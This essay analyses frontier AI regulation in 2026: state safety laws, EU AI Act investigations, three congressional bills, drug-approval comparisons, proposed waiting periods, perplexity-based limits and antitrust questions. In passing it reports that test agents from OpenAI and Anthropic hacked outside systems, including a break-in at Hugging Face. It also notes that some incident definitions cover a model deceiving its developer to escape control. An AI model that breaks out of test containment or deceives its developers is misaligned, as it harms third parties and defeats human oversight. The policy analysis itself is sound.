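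The state laws make a company's promises legally binding, but the company writes most of them itself. It can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. California does not seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53, and New York cannot impose one until its own law takes effect.

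The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the harm that chatbots have visibly caused. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does at least $1 billion in damage. Mental health crises spread across separate conversations would not qualify, however many there were. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws' definitions of a reportable incident mostly require actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control. So it is unclear whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count.

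Internal use is another weak point. OpenAI meets SB 53 through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models the company has released but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases."

The state penalties are small. In the earlier example, a company gained $20 million by dropping some tests, so a $1 million fine would not have changed its decision, even if the company had been certain to pay it. An EU fine could change such a decision. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million, so even a 5% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €30 million.

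The European Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It does not approve models in advance. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, normally send the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model, but they do not have to wait for an answer.

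### Does European law cover tests before a launch?

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents hacked other systems during tests. The investigations could begin as soon as December 2026. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The argument is strong for the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

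The better of two possible replies is that the Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. That duty would mean little if it began only at launch. The other reply is that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. This reply is weaker because nobody planned the break-in, and the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory.

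All sides agree that a company must have tested such a model by the time it sells it in the EU, but they disagree about whether the Commission can punish a company for testing it dangerously. If the lawyers are right, the EU could require OpenAI to test for hacking ability but could not use the AI Act to require adequate barriers during those tests.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

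| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Testers | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Evaluation and government approval | Tests against binding government standards, before internal use as well |

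The clearest permission rule is the MONITOR Act, a bill whose announcement by Schiff was carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December. It would write into law what the White House already does case by case. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the present system "ad hoc governance", in which testing is voluntary but the White House can stop a release through executive orders and export controls. This can happen abruptly, as it did in June, when a government order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for every customer.

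Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three drafts. Only it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, so a company would bear more of the loss from an incident like the one at Hugging Face. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, enough time for about 15 model releases at the recent pace of Google's Flash line.

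The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft published in June. That draft would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, IAPP's *A view from DC* reports. A violation left uncorrected for a month could have cost a company $30 million, ten times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The version introduced in July applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as California's (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models (Policy Gradients, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*). The revised bill drops this override, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, is not formally a sponsor.

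All three proposals depend on having enough competent testers. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small for systematic testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a similar plan from OpenAI, warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, because they would have roughly five leading companies to examine.

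Congress also has little time to act. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What drug approval buys, and what it delays

The United States has long applied a permission rule to medicine. Nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. To seek approval, a company tests the drug on people, usually for years, and submits the results. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for urgent ones.

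Requiring approval before sale protects patients before anyone has proved that a drug is harmful. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to clear thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she found the safety evidence too thin. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. At the time, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so Kelsey had to keep asking for more data. Congress ended that rule in 1962. A law on AI models would also have to settle whether a company can release a model if the regulator does not object in time.

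Approval rules also stop some of the racing between companies, since a drug company can't get ahead of a rival by skipping trials. But patients have to wait for good drugs as well as bad ones. Officials also have reason to be too cautious, because the public notices people harmed by an approved drug more easily than people who died waiting for one.

Whether a safety review does more good than harm depends on how long it takes. To use invented numbers, suppose that users gain $100 million a month from a new AI model, that one model in 50 is dangerous enough to cause $50 billion of harm, and that reviewers catch half of the dangerous ones. Reviewing each model then prevents $500 million of expected harm. A three-month review is worth the $300 million it costs users, but a ten-month review costs them $1 billion, twice the harm it prevents. A slow regulator can therefore do more harm than good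 even if it makes the right decisions.

A drug-style approval process suits AI poorly, mainly because AI models are updated so often. A drug stays the same after approval, so its trial results still apply, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. With a new model arriving every 35 days, eight newer ones would be waiting by the end of a ten-month review. Exempting updates from review would not solve this, because the version of ChatGPT that flattered users in April 2025 was an update.

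The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Changes within an approved plan need no new application. A chatbot regulator could similarly approve a set of tests, their pass marks and a procedure for staged release, then let the company update the model as long as each update passes the tests and follows the procedure. This would catch known problems quickly, but a fault like flattery could still get through if the plan didn't include a test for it.

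### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to control the general pace of progress. The government could block an unacceptably dangerous model, even one a company planned to use only internally, but would have to follow a set procedure to avoid arbitrary decisions.

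The speed limit includes a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each new model helps build a better one, progress can become too fast for safety staff to follow. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The wait interrupts this cycle without keeping the model from customers.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest even a rule that binds everyone would slow progress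 only modestly.

Johnson reports that Amodei considered two approaches to managing the general pace. The government could cap the computing power companies use for AI research, or block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Amodei prefers blocking because it rewards companies for making their models safer, while Lifland prefers caps. Caps would probably be easier to enforce, since a regulator can count chips more easily than judge whether a safeguard is good enough, but they would restrict careful and careless companies alike.

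Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and would override some state rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

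The November essay is much stronger. In it, Amodei writes that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). It would be reassuring if Anthropic sent lawmakers a new draft that matched the essay.

### OpenAI's limits and the dispute over perplexity

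Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI also wants binding national rules, but only for the few companies building the most capable models. He wrote that companies should also have to notify an organisation promptly if their models break through its security and reach protected systems or data. This would fill the gap in the state laws that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

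On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity as the measure, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word (or part of a word), gives a probability to every possible next one. If it gave the n words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

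(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The measure is attractive for an agreement between rivals because it gives a single number that companies can calculate easily during pre-training, before a model has learned to act as an agent. Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold takes far more judgement, as OpenAI found with Astra's hacking ability.

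Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies can easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep increasing its model's abilities through reinforcement learning. The limit might even encourage the kind of training that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Perplexity alone is a poor basis for a limit, though it might still work as an early warning that triggers other tests.

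### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the document has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

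The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A signatory that delays a model for outside testing could therefore lose customers to Google, and the document sets no penalty for a signatory that decides testing was not appropriate. The shared alerts are more promising. Companies lose few sales by sharing them, and the alerts can help even companies that distrust each other, since agents that escape from one company's tests may attack another's systems.

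### Do these rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. On this view, the leading companies want heavy regulation because they can afford lawyers and auditors, while new competitors cannot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before.

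Anthropic's October draft gives the suspicion some support, since it would have let companies pay their evaluators and narrowed the government's power to block them. But laws can protect small companies by exempting them, as SB 53 mostly does for developers with revenue of up to $500 million. A waiting period also hurts the leader most, because followers can catch up in the meantime, so a company seeking only to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for one.

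Some opponents accept federal rules but want them to replace state law. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a patchwork of regulation is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This is a fair complaint about three states that demand similar reports in different forms, but it is weaker against stricter state safety standards, because a company that meets the strictest one can usually sell the same model everywhere.

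### Foreign competitors and open weights

A US law cannot make a Chinese developer wait. In the British tests that Commey cited, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If foreign developers did not wait, Lifland's estimated two-month delay to automated AI research would erase about 30% to 50% of a lead that size. The longer delay he expects for other white-collar work could erase most or all of it.

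Amodei shares this concern and opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports export controls to preserve its lead. Lifland, by contrast, argues that a lead of months cannot be enough if making advanced AI safe takes many years, so the United States needs an agreement with China.

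Open-weight models pose a different problem because nobody can withdraw them after release. Lehane warns against turning safety law into a policy on open weights and points out that most open models compete on cost and control, not on being the most capable. Rules based on capability would not apply to those models. They would still have to cover an open model that reached the frontier, for which a check before release matters most.

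### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a promise by AI companies to delay their models could look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

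European law has sometimes been more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine manufacturers to agree to stop making their least efficient models, because the energy savings outweighed the loss of choice. An AI agreement with clear safety benefits might get similar treatment, though its members would have to show that they needed to restrict competition to achieve those benefits.

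Companies can share incident alerts or a common way to measure perplexity with fairly little legal risk, but jointly deciding to hold back products for 60 days is risky. A statute removes most of this risk, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. This is a strong reason to prefer legislation for the measures that would slow companies down most.

### Critics who want more

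Other critics think the proposals do far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver needs to stop the car. Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, and to resume only if negotiations with China fail.

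These critics and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. A waiting period is well worth the delay if a few more months of work on alignment and security would make the next models safe, but it changes little if learning to control much more capable systems would take at least a decade. Lifland supports the 60-to-90-day wait anyway, as a first step that would give companies and regulators practice in slowing down.
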